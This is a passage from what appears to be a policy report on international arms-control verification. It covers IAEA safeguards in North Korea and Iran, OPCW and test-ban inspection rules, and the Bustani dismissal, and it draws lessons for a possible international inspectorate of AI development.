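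Commercial rivalry explains many of these limits. Because the treaty exempts the recognised nuclear powers from inspections, West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not their American and British competitors. In 1967 the United States and Britain offered to open their civil plants to the agency so that their companies would share the burden.

Members can also get training and technical help in return. The agency's founding statute, quoted in Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), makes spreading the benefits of atomic energy an objective. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could similarly attract members by sharing safe applications of AI. This might persuade countries with little AI industry to join, but the United States and China already have what such a body could offer.

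Under the model agreement, the agency could request a special inspection at places outside the agreed points if it thought a government's information inadequate. The government had to consent, but if it refused, the board could declare access "essential and urgent" and eventually report the matter to the UN Security Council. For two decades, the agency never used this power to look for a hidden site.

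### The Additional Protocol

The routine inspection system could miss undeclared work, as it did in Iraq. Inspectors regularly visited the declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and the accounts balanced because all the declared material was there. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium in other buildings of the same complex.

The retrospective *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* reports that the board responded in 1992 by confirming that the existing agreements also covered undeclared material, and later approved new methods that those agreements already allowed. Other measures needed fresh consent, so in 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, which each state can choose to adopt.

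A state that adopts the Additional Protocol must report much more, including its uranium mines, its manufacture of centrifuge parts and the use of every building at a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for a building on a site they are already visiting. They can also wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material at other locations they choose. The host may use managed access to protect commercial secrets. A government now accepts any inspector it does not reject within three months.

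More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force. As of 2025, Egypt and Brazil had not signed it. Egypt objects to taking on new duties while Israel stays outside the non-proliferation treaty. Brazil says the nuclear powers should disarm first, and it wants to protect its enrichment technology. In 2004 it hid the centrifuges at its Resende plant behind panels, and the agency agreed to verify the plant by inspecting the pipes and the material going in and out. Some outsiders suspected that Brazil was hiding the origin of its centrifuge design, but the agency could check the uranium without knowing where the design came from.

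Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, though it applied it voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to February 2021. The IAEA's director general wrote in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026) that the agency cannot credibly rule out undeclared nuclear work in Iran without the protocol.

### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The country declared that it had separated plutonium from reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors wiped surfaces at the plant in Yongbyon and had laboratories, some of them American, analyse the particles. Plutonium gradually decays into americium, which chemical separation removes, so the amount of americium in a particle shows when someone last separated it. The particles had different ages, so North Korea had evidently separated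 plutonium at least three times, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The samples showed that the declaration was false, but not whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. Inspectors could have determined that by testing waste from the process. American satellites had photographed two places near the plant that seemed to contain waste, and pictures from different dates showed that workers had covered the lower storey of one building with earth and planted over an older dump. North Korea said both were military sites with no nuclear purpose.

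On 9 February 1993 the director general, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of the two sites, and North Korea refused. Later that month the board viewed the American images in a closed session. Members who distrusted Washington did not have to rely on the images alone, because the agency's own samples had already revealed a discrepancy. The images showed where to look for an explanation. On 25 February the board gave North Korea a month to admit the inspectors.

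North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the treaty. It complained about American military exercises with South Korea and said that the agency was demanding access to military bases on the word of an enemy. It argued that giving in would legitimise American espionage and lead to the exposure of all its bases. In April the board found North Korea in non-compliance by 28 votes to 2, with China and Libya against, and reported it to the Security Council, which only called on it to comply. In June, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect.

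The complaint was accurate about the source of the images. They came from satellites run by the intelligence services of North Korea's opponents in the Korean War, which had ended in an armistice rather than a peace treaty. But the complaint was also a pretext, because a state with an honest declaration would not have had plutonium of three different ages. North Korea could have offered managed access, for example by letting inspectors drill for samples at the dump while the surroundings were covered. It did not, and a 1994 deal with Washington let it keep the two sites closed for years. It left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

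### How the agency checks what it is told

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building nuclear plants. Three years later the United States gave the agency documents, reportedly from an Iranian laptop, that described work on explosives, uranium conversion and fitting a missile with a payload that looked like a nuclear warhead. The agency could lawfully accept the files because its statute asks members to hand over information they consider helpful, but it could not tell from the files alone whether they were real.

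The agency's analysts compared the intelligence from member states with other information, such as what inspectors had seen, what Iran had tried to buy abroad, and what people involved in the nuclear black market said in interviews. They also looked for details that a forger would be unlikely to know. By November 2011 the agency had material from more than ten member states, and it judged this material to be "overall, credible". The number of states is weaker evidence than it seems, because intelligence services share information and some of them may have had the same source.

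Iran called the documents forgeries. It could not examine most of them, because the states that supplied them would not let the agency hand over copies. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general until 2009, objected to this restriction. Iran therefore had a fair complaint about the procedure, whether or not it had worked on weapons. In 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until 2003, that some work had continued afterwards, and that there were no credible signs of any after 2009.

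Physical samples gave the agency a better way to check intelligence from members. In 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive of nuclear records from a warehouse in Tehran, and Israel shared material from it. Its prime minister also publicly named another warehouse, at Turquzabad, as a secret nuclear store. The agency replied that it took no information at face value. Inspectors visited Turquzabad early in 2019, after Iran had removed the contents, and found uranium particles there and later at other undeclared sites. Israel was hardly a neutral source, but the agency could now question Iran about the agency's own laboratory results. Iran suggested that saboteurs might have left some of the traces, but the agency accepted none of Iran's explanations.

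### Iran's charge that the inspectors are spies

Iran has often used its right to reject inspectors. It barred 38 of them in 2007, after the Security Council imposed sanctions, and in 2023 it barred about a third of the core group of inspectors most experienced with its enrichment plants. The agency protested but could not overrule Iran. The right lets a government keep out suspected spies, but also the inspectors most likely to notice a change.

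The accusations grew more serious when assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012. Iranian officials said the killers had used names obtained from the agency. In September 2012 Fereydoun Abbasi, who ran Iran's atomic energy organisation and had survived one of the attacks, said saboteurs might have infiltrated the agency. He pointed out that explosives had cut the power lines to the Fordow enrichment plant a day before inspectors asked for a surprise visit. At about the same time he told a newspaper that Iran had sometimes given out false information to mislead foreign spies.

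After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear plants in June 2025, Iran accused the agency of helping them. The director general, Rafael Grossi, "vigorously" rejected this and said nobody could believe a report would set off a military attack (Massoud, 2025, *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran*). Iranian media had published what they called captured Israeli documents proving that he worked with Israel, but no independent expert has authenticated them.

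Nobody has publicly proved that an inspector gave Iran's enemies a target or a name. The attackers also had other sources. American, British and French intelligence agencies were watching Fordow before Iran declared it in 2009, so they cannot have learned of it from inspectors. Israel emptied the archive in Tehran, an operation the agency could not have helped with. Inspectors know how the halls are laid out and where Iran keeps its material, which would be useful to an air force, but nobody has shown that this knowledge reached one.

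But information leaves the agency in other ways. The United States sits on the board and receives its reports. The June 2026 report names 22 Iranian facilities by city and estimates the stock of each grade of uranium to a tenth of a kilogram. Such reports are confidential when they go out, but journalists usually get them the same day. AFP did so with the latest one, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In 2004 the Washington Post reported that the Bush administration had listened to dozens of ElBaradei's telephone calls with Iranian diplomats. In a leaked 2009 cable, American diplomats wrote that his successor, Yukiya Amano, was on their side on every important decision, including how to handle Iran.

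The cable is evidence of sympathy rather than leaks. But Iran is right that much of what the agency learns reaches Washington, even if every inspector is honest. Most of this information passes through a channel that Iran, then a US ally, accepted when it signed its safeguards agreement in the 1970s.

### Findings, bombs and closed doors, 2025–26

On 31 May 2025 Grossi sent the board a comprehensive assessment of the undeclared sites. On 12 June the board found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over those sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities there on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw its inspectors.

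Israel had prepared its attack for months, so the resolution did not cause it. Grossi also said publicly that week that the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon. But a finding can still make an attack easier to justify, and governments that see how soon the attack followed the resolution may conclude that a critical report could help lead to one.

Iran's president signed a law on 2 July suspending cooperation with the agency. The law's supporters cited safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Grossi had told the board on 13 June that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. He had also reminded it of resolutions that call such attacks a violation of international law, but Iran wanted him to condemn the attackers.

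The agency maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The model agreement does let a state restrict access in unusual circumstances if it promptly arranges with the agency another way to do the work. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, tried a similar arrangement in Cairo on 9 September 2025, but within a day they disagreed about what they had signed. Daily Sabah's *New cooperation framework with Iran to cover 'all facilities'* (2025) reports that Grossi told the board the deal covered all facilities, including the bombed ones, while Araghchi said it created no access and the two sides would have to negotiate access later.

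Grossi told the board that by 19 November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but to none of the bombed ones (IAEA, 2025). The board demanded a full account of Iran's uranium on 20 November, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, blamed the situation on the attacks (Najafi, 2025).

On 2 February 2026 Iran told the agency that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Four days later the agency wrote that commercial satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. It also asked about a new enrichment plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan, because it still did not know the plant's exact location. Iran repeated its position the same day. On 18 February the agency offered to examine the plant's design in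 Tehran instead of at the site. Grossi attended talks between the two governments in Geneva on 26 February. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped for a second time.

| Date | What inspectors could reach in Iran |
|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | Nothing; the agency had decided to withdraw its inspectors |
| 19 November 2025 | Many undamaged facilities, no bombed ones |
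| 28 February 2026 | Nothing; inspections stopped when the new attacks began |
| 1–3 June 2026 | The Bushehr power plant |
| 12–15 September 2026 | The Bushehr power plant |
| 19 November 2026 | Bombed sites still closed |

On 10 June 2026, the IAEA's board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to tell Iran to declare its uranium and admit inspectors. On 9 September it voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, its first such referral of Iran in 20 years, with Russia, China and Niger voting against (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Russia and China have vetoes in the Council, so it will probably do nothing. They and Iran said in a joint statement that the referral had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Later that month, Iran's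 president said his country would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement.

Positions had hardly moved by November. Grossi proposed "gradual, technical steps" towards the inspectors' return. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reported that Iran had told the agency inspections could not resume until the American military threat ended, and that the United States struck an Iranian missile site on 17 November. In a joint statement two days after the strike, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to visiting the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Reza Najafi replied that holding Iran responsible confused cause and effect and blamed the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued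 military threats* (2026) from Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster.

A deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, had made a more specific accusation on 15 November. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reported him as saying that the agency probably wanted to inspect the sites to judge how well American weapons had worked. Whatever the agency's motive, inspectors looking for uranium at Fordow would see whether the bombs had reached the centrifuges, and the United States would receive their report.

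The missing uranium poses the same problem. Before the attacks Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which contains about 265 kilograms of the isotope used in bombs. After further enrichment, this would be enough for ten weapons by the agency's yardstick of 25 kilograms each. Iran will refuse to say where the uranium is whether it is hiding it to build a bomb or only wants to keep it from being bombed or seized.

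Fear of attack explains Iran's other refusals less well. Iran had failed to explain the old uranium traces for six years before anyone bombed its plants. In the months before the June 2026 report, it also gave no access to ten other facilities that the 2025 attacks had left undamaged, such as research reactors and laboratories in Tehran. It opened only Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel and where Iran has little to hide. Iran's complaint about espionage was therefore largely a pretext before June 2025, at least for the traces, but has since become a serious reason to keep inspectors away from places where the uranium might be.

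### The dispute over country-wide assessments

For decades the agency decided how often to visit a plant mainly by how much nuclear material the plant held. Japan and Canada, which have large civil nuclear industries, received many visits although few people suspected them of anything. The agency gradually began to plan its inspections for each country as a whole, an approach it calls the "State-level concept". Its analysts ask how a country could make a bomb if it tried, and inspectors concentrate on the most likely routes. The agency uses everything it knows about the country, including third-party intelligence.

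Russia led the opposition from 2012. Its diplomats argued that the secretariat had expanded its powers without the members' approval, and that a system based on judgement would allow political bias, whereas a fixed formula treated every state alike. They objected most to the use of intelligence, because a hostile government might supply false information that the accused state could not check. Russia wanted the agency to rely on declarations and its own inspections, and wanted any state that supplied other information to defend it openly.

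The IAEA (2014) replied that the concept applied to all states and stayed within the existing legal framework, and that the agency considered a state's activities only within the scope of that state's safeguards agreement. It also assured members that it gained no new rights and would review any information before using it. The 1972 model agreement partly supports this reply. Its criteria for routine inspections already include the character of a country's whole nuclear industry, its dealings with other countries, and how independent plant operators are of the officials who keep the accounts, but they do not include foreign intelligence.

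Russia had political reasons to object. It was defending Iran at the time, and its relations with the West collapsed over Ukraine in 2014. As a recognised nuclear power, it has little to fear from safeguards itself. But Brazil and Argentina, which had nuclear industries to protect and no such quarrel with the West, had similar doubts. The agency kept the concept, and Russia still tries to limit the secretariat to technical work. In November 2025 its delegation to the IAEA argued against a new board resolution on Iran on the grounds that Grossi's report contained no request for one (*Statement by the delegation of the Russian Federation*, 2025).

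The agency can lose trust whether it decides where to look by formula or by judgement. A formula lets a government check whether it is being treated like everyone else, but it also lets a government that plans to cheat predict where the agency will look. Leaving the choice to analysts makes cheating riskier, but an honest government then has to trust that they chose fairly.

### What outside intelligence buys

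Without tips from its members, the agency would have had little reason to ask for access to the two sites at Yongbyon or to visit the warehouse at Turquzabad. Its work also suffers when members withhold what they know. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria that the United States later identified as a nearly finished reactor, and neither country had told the agency about it beforehand. By the time inspectors arrived the next year, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. The inspectors found some uranium particles, but Syria refused most of their later requests.

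Using a member's tip gives the accused government grounds to object. It can say, often truthfully, that the evidence comes from an enemy, that it isn't allowed to see all of the evidence, and that the enemy will read the results. The agency can weaken this objection by confirming the tip with its own samples before it makes any demand, as it did in North Korea. It can also use commercial satellite images, which anyone can buy. When the agency used such images to raise the issue of traffic at Isfahan, Iran still refused, but it could not blame a secret source.

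An AI inspectorate would find it harder than the nuclear agency does to confirm a tip independently. Uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, even in an emptied building. A training run leaves mainly files, which its owners can delete or move. To learn what an undeclared data centre had been computing, the inspectorate would have to enter it or trust the intelligence service that reported it.

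## Voting rules, accusations and staff independence in the chemical weapons and test-ban treaties

Inspectors can enter a site that a government has not declared only if someone has the authority to send them. The IAEA's director general can ask for access, but the host can refuse, as North Korea did in 1993. The chemical weapons and test-ban treaties, both negotiated in the 1990s, give every member the right to demand an inspection of any other member. Both also give a council of members a say in whether the inspection goes ahead, but under opposite voting rules.

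### Who may order an inspection

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a member may request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless the 41-member Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it. Stopping it takes three quarters of all the members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The council may stop an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

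The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), by contrast, allows an inspection to go ahead only if at least 30 of the council's 51 members vote for it within 96 hours. Again, the two states in dispute may speak but not vote.

The two rules treat abstentions differently. In a 2002 vote on another matter, the OPCW's council split 17 to 5, with 18 abstentions. If its members had split the same way over a challenge inspection, with 17 for and 5 against, the inspection would have gone ahead, because 5 votes is far short of the 31 needed to block it. It would not have gone ahead under a rule like the test ban's, which would require about 24 votes in favour in a council of that size. Many governments would rather not take sides between the United States and China, so in an AI inspectorate the choice between these rules could decide whether either country was ever inspected.

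| | Chemical weapons treaty | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Votes that decide | 31 of 41 to stop an inspection | 30 of 51 to approve one |
| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Whom an abstention helps | The accuser | The accused |
| Evidence for the request | Any appropriate information | Shared sensors or national technical means |
| Least notice before inspectors arrive | 12 hours | 24 hours |
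| Possible penalty for abuse | Paying for the inspection | Losing the right to request inspections or sit on the council for a time |

The test-ban council also keeps more control once inspectors are in the country. It receives a progress report within 25 days and can end the inspection by a majority vote of its members. Inspectors need approval by the same majority before they drill. Negotiators could accept this caution because an underground explosion leaves a cavity and radioactive gases that inspectors can look for weeks later. A four-day delay would do more harm in an AI inspection because most of the evidence is files, which can be deleted.

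### Managed access, step by step

An annex to the chemical weapons treaty sets out what happens after the request. On arrival, the team tells the host which site it wants to see. The host may propose a wider boundary than the one in the request, and must bring the team to the site within 36 hours of its arrival in the country. The two sides then have up to 72 hours to agree on a boundary. If they cannot agree, the host's proposed boundary is used.

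While the dispute continues, the inspectors watch the exits. They may photograph the traffic and check departing lorries, but they may not search people or private cars. The host must let them inside within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

Before inspectors enter, the host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It can insist that inspectors test samples only for chemicals on the treaty's lists. It can also ask them to pick a number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them, and in exceptional cases it can admit only one inspector to a room. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is not a weapon. The final report, which goes to all members, describes how much access the host gave.

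OPCW inspectors use some of the same methods on routine visits. An article in War on the Rocks describes "blinding software" that shows them only whether a given chemical is present, so they do not learn what else a company makes. A host may also insist that samples stay in the country.

The test-ban treaty has similar protections. The text published by the CTBTO, the organisation set up to run the treaty, requires inspectors to start with the least intrusive methods where possible. It also gives the host 48 hours to comment on the draft report and identify anything irrelevant that should stay confidential. The host may not use these protections to conceal a violation, but only someone who has seen what it is withholding can tell whether it is doing so.

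One weakness of these rules at a data centre is that guards at the gate, who can stop a lorry full of nerve agent, could not stop a file leaving through a cable or on a drive in an employee's pocket. An AI inspectorate would have to secure the network connections and computer logs before negotiating the boundary, and the host would regard that step as a serious intrusion in itself.

### Why members have not used challenge inspections

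In the chemical weapons treaty's first 24 years, no member requested a challenge inspection, although some members suspected others of violations. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty, and Cuba accused the United States of breaking it at Guantanamo Bay. After a former Russian spy was poisoned in Salisbury in 2018, Britain blamed Russia, but it invited the OPCW to take samples in England rather than demanding to see a Russian laboratory.

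One deterrent to requesting an inspection is that the accuser must supply the information behind its suspicion. Doing so may reveal a spy or an intercepted telephone line, which is the problem Carnegie and Carson describe. The accused can also request an inspection in return, and may name a site where the accuser has secrets of its own.

A more important deterrent may be the risk that inspectors find nothing. Suppose a government is 80 per cent sure that a plant makes weapons, and that inspectors would find proof half the time if it does. There is then a 60 per cent chance that they will find nothing. If they do find nothing, an observer who started with the same suspicion should still see a two in three chance that the plant makes weapons. But the accused state would announce that inspectors had cleared it, and few foreign ministries would do this calculation.

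The voting rule may make this worse. Because the council can hardly ever stop a challenge inspection, the accuser alone takes the blame for a mistaken one, whereas 30 governments that had voted for it would share the blame. This is speculative, because no test-ban inspection has taken place either. That treaty is not in force because 44 named states must ratify it first, and several, including the United States and China, have not.

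Members also have gentler methods. A state that receives a request for clarification must answer within ten days, and the council can ask experts to examine the case. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, judges that the OPCW has successfully managed various lapses through methods ranging from informal clarification to technical assistance. These methods suit a government that has filled in a form wrongly, but they are weak against one that is lying. The Arms Control Association (2021) urged members to set a precedent for challenge inspections. Setting it would be easier if the first inspection took place somewhere unimportant, because each year without one makes a request look more hostile.

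### The test-ban dispute over intelligence

The test-ban negotiators, who met in Geneva from 1994 to 1996, argued over what evidence could justify an inspection. The United States wanted to use evidence from national technical means, such as satellites, while China wanted inspection requests to rest on data from the treaty's own sensors. China's negotiators feared that the few states with good satellites could demand inspections wherever they liked, and that states would pass off information from spies as evidence from technical means.

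In 1993 the United States said that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of American surveillance at sea, a search in a Saudi port found none. China's grievance was that the United States had forced an inspection based on secret intelligence that turned out to be wrong.

*China and the CTBT Negotiations*, an account sympathetic to Beijing, names abuse of on-site inspections as one of two issues on which China held firm towards the end of the talks. Records of the Conference on Disarmament, where the talks took place, show that positions had moved little shortly before the deadline of 28 June 1996. Canada's ambassador, who moderated the talks on inspections, complained that many delegations were still "digging deeper trenches".

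Under the compromise, a request may rest on data from the shared sensors, on "relevant technical information" from national technical means, or on both. But a state must have obtained that technical information in a way consistent with international law, which elsewhere in the treaty includes respect for sovereignty. A satellite photograph would qualify, but an informant's word would not be enough. A photograph from an aircraft that had flown over China without permission could at least be challenged. The chemical weapons treaty has no such limit on sources.

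Members of the test-ban treaty also promised not to interfere with one another's national technical means, though they may shield sensitive sites unrelated to testing. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found non-interference promises only in bilateral treaties, so this multilateral promise is a useful exception, even though the treaty has yet to take effect.

China also won a higher voting threshold. It had wanted two thirds of the council, or 34 votes, to approve an inspection, while the chairman's draft required a simple majority of 26. In the summer of 1996 the United States and China settled on 30, halfway between the two. That number had no basis in seismology, and neither did the three or seven inspections a year that Kennedy and Khrushchev had discussed.

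China's complaint was probably sincere, though also convenient. China kept testing until July 1996 and was slow to give up what it called peaceful nuclear explosions. But it accepted inspectors and sensors on its territory, and its demands concerned who could send the inspectors and on what evidence. A state planning to cheat would have made the same demands, so they alone cannot show whether China was sincere. Washington and Beijing agreed from early on that the IAEA should not verify the treaty. The Acronym Institute's *The Treaty Provisions* reports that both strongly opposed this option, which Sweden, Egypt and Brazil wanted, and the negotiators created a separate organisation.

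### Sensors that report to everyone

The treaty's sensor network avoids much of this dispute. Its stations detect tremors in the ground, sound in the oceans, and low-frequency sound and radioactive particles in the air. The host country owns and operates each station, while the organisation pays most of the costs for the main network and checks that the data are authentic. A data centre in Vienna receives the results and must give every member equal access to all raw and processed data.

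A small country can therefore check an American accusation against the same recordings that American analysts use. The staff in Vienna process the data, but governments decide whether anyone has broken the treaty. Because every member may read the data, the staff have no secret file to leak to one of them.

The network began working long before the treaty could take effect. Tibor Tóth, the organisation's head, reported in a comment printed in *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009) that 20 stations around the world detected North Korea's small nuclear test in 2006, when the network was 60 per cent complete.

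Countries that host monitoring stations can still interrupt the data. After an accident with a nuclear-powered missile killed several people in northern Russia in August 2019, some Russian stations that sample the air stopped transmitting. Russia said that sending the data was voluntary. But the interruption was itself informative, because everyone could see which stations had stopped and when.

Sharing seismic data carries little risk because a recording of an earthquake reveals almost nothing about the country where it was made. Continuous readings from an AI data centre, however, could reveal when a company was training a new model and roughly how large the model was. Governments might accept a shared network that published only monthly totals of electricity use, but a network that published detailed readings would give every member, including the least trustworthy, information that an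 inspector might have kept confidential.

### The biological weapons protocol

The United States had pressed others to accept intrusive inspections, but refused them for biological weapons. The 1972 treaty banning these weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme after joining it, partly inside a nominally civilian drug enterprise. From 1995 members negotiated a protocol to add verification. By the spring of 2001 Tóth, who then chaired the talks, had produced a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their biodefence work and certain laboratories and factories, accept randomly timed visits to them, and face investigation if another member accused them of a violation.

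On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that his government would not support the draft, even with changes. He argued that it would not catch cheats and would endanger biodefence secrets and confidential business information. The first objection had some force, because a weapons plant can be small and use the same fermenters as a vaccine plant, and a government that wanted to hide one would not declare it. The draft's supporters, including the European Union, thought that visits would still make cheating harder and riskier, and that managed access would protect the hosts' sensitive information.

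The American drug industry had been lobbying against routine visits for years. Its companies feared that inspectors would learn how they grew their organisms, or that a visit would make the public suspect them of making germ weapons. They were more willing to let inspectors investigate a specific accusation, provided that members first voted for it. The test-ban treaty also requires such a vote, and the companies wanted one for the same reason China did.

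Their fear of having organisms stolen resembles AI companies' fear of having model weights stolen. A competitor who steals a sample of an ordinary chemical still has to work out how to manufacture it, but a stolen production strain can reproduce. A few cells on a swab might contain years of research. The chemical industry, which had less to lose from a sample, helped negotiate the chemical weapons treaty and supported it.

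Washington wanted to protect its own secret germ research as well as companies' business secrets. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb, assembled a small germ plant from commercial parts, and planned to make a strain of anthrax that might resist vaccines. Officials called the work defensive, although government lawyers had disagreed about whether the bomb was legal. Inspectors might well have asked about these projects, so the companies' complaint, though sincere, also suited the government.

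The United States also attached conditions to the chemical weapons treaty. Its 1998 law implementing the treaty lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security and forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. The treaty contains no such right of refusal. American diplomats had proposed challenge inspections without one in 1984, before their government backed away from "anywhere, anytime" inspections in the missile talks. An AI treaty would face similar scrutiny from lawyers and legislators, and an American negotiator's promise to admit inspectors would mean little until Congress had written it into law.

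### The removal of José Bustani

The chemical weapons treaty forbids the director-general and staff from taking instructions from any government, and the test-ban treaty uses almost the same wording. This rule did not stop the OPCW's members from voting to dismiss its director-general in 2002.

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the organisation's first director-general. Members renewed his appointment by acclamation in May 2000, a year before his first term ended. The American representative asked him to resign on 28 February 2002, according to *Judgment No. 2232*, the ruling in a case Bustani later brought before the Administrative Tribunal, a court for international officials. The United States accused him of poor financial management, secrecy and destroying staff morale. Bustani responded to the accusations and did not resign.

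On 21 March the United States asked the Executive Council to call for his resignation. Seventeen members voted for the motion, 5 voted against and 18 abstained. It failed because such motions need the votes of two thirds of all council members, or 28. The United States then called a special session of the Conference, where every member state has a vote. On 22 April the Conference dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The Conference needs two thirds of the votes for and against, so abstentions do not count. The 48 states in favour were 87 per cent of those voting for or against, but slightly less than half of those present.

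Bustani said that Washington had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. He has also said that its real motive was Iraq, which he was trying to persuade to join the treaty. Iraq's membership would have brought in his inspectors and weakened the argument for an invasion. John Bolton, the American official who led the campaign against him, has insisted that Bustani was removed for incompetence. The Tribunal did not decide between these explanations, because it could rule on the dismissal without doing so.

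The judges found the dismissal unlawful because the reasons in the Conference's decision were "extremely vague" and Bustani had no chance to defend himself before an independent body. They wrote that if members could dismiss the head of an organisation whenever they liked, its officials would be vulnerable to pressure and political change. Dismissal for grave misconduct might be lawful, but only after a fair procedure. The judges awarded Bustani his pay up to May 2005 and 50,000 euros in damages.

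By the time of the ruling in July 2003, Bustani's successor had been in office for a year, and Bustani had not asked for his job back. Replacing a director-general whom the largest contributor disliked had cost the members a salary. The damage to the organisation's reputation is harder to measure. Bustani's successor knew that he could be removed too, and any government that received an unfavourable finding could question whether he had been free to reach a different one.

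Ordinary staff also have weak protection, because the OPCW normally limits their service to seven years. The limit brings in new expertise, but it means that inspectors must soon look for other work, often with the governments or companies they came from. An AI inspectorate would face the same difficulty with engineers, whose skills go out of date faster.

### The power to name perpetrators

For its first two decades, the OPCW could establish whether chemical weapons had been used but did not identify who had used them. In 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint team with the OPCW to identify those behind attacks in Syria. The team blamed Syrian forces for several attacks, including one with sarin in April 2017, and the group Islamic State for others. Russia, Syria's ally, disputed the findings and vetoed the team's renewal in 2017.

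After the Salisbury poisoning, Britain and its allies asked for a special session of the OPCW's Conference. McLeish's *Chemical weapons* records that on 27 June 2018 the members voted 82 to 24 for the British proposal, with 26 abstentions. The votes in favour made up 77 per cent of the votes cast but came from only 42 per cent of the membership. Russia, China, India, Iran and South Africa voted against.

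The OPCW's decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) directed the secretariat to identify those who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Anywhere else, the director-general could help identify the culprits only if the country where the attack took place asked. Britain could request this help after an attack in Salisbury, but no country could use the decision to send investigators to Moscow.

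In *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov*, Kalamanov (2018) argued for Russia that members had never agreed to a power to assign blame when they joined, so they would have to amend the treaty to create one. He added that assigning blame was part of the power to coerce states, which belonged to the Security Council alone. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Bassam Al-Sabbagh*, Syria's ambassador, Al-Sabbagh (2018), called the decision politicised and without legal basis.

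Supporters replied that the treaty lets the Conference decide any matter within its scope, and that identifying an attacker is part of upholding a ban on attacks. According to McLeish, Britain denied that the vote was about taking sides between great powers. Both legal positions are arguable. The treaty already has the council decide, after a challenge inspection, "whether any non-compliance has occurred", which comes close to assigning blame. But the treaty leaves that judgement to governments, whereas the 2018 decision had international staff name the perpetrators.

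The choice of procedure also determined who could block the change. The two procedures that Russia called lawful were a treaty amendment, which a single negative vote defeats, and a Security Council decision, which Russia can veto. Either would have let Russia protect Syria. Gromyko had defended the veto on atomic violations in 1946 for much the same reason.

Russia was also spying on the organisation it accused of political bias. On 13 April 2018 Dutch intelligence caught Russian military intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network, and expelled them. The secretariat found no sign that they had obtained anything. An international body that held test results or weights from leading AI models would be a much more valuable target, and its members would need to worry about espionage against the body as well as inspections of their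 own facilities.

### Did the power to blame reduce cooperation?

Russia's envoy warned after the vote that the organisation's future was in question, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Envoy*. The first consequence was a dispute over the budget, which included the new work. When the council voted in October 2018, the budget received 27 votes, one short of the 28 it needed. In November the full Conference voted 82 to 30 against a proposal by China and Russia for a working group to review the new power, and passed the budget by 99 to 27. The OPCW's members had agreed on all previous budgets without a vote, according to Gulf Times' *Chemical arms body wins more funding*.

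The new investigators reported in April 2020 that they had reasonable grounds to believe Syria's air force had carried out three chemical attacks in March 2017. This was the first time the secretariat had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Because Syria refused to deal with them, the investigators relied on witnesses, samples, satellite images and information from other governments. In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions.

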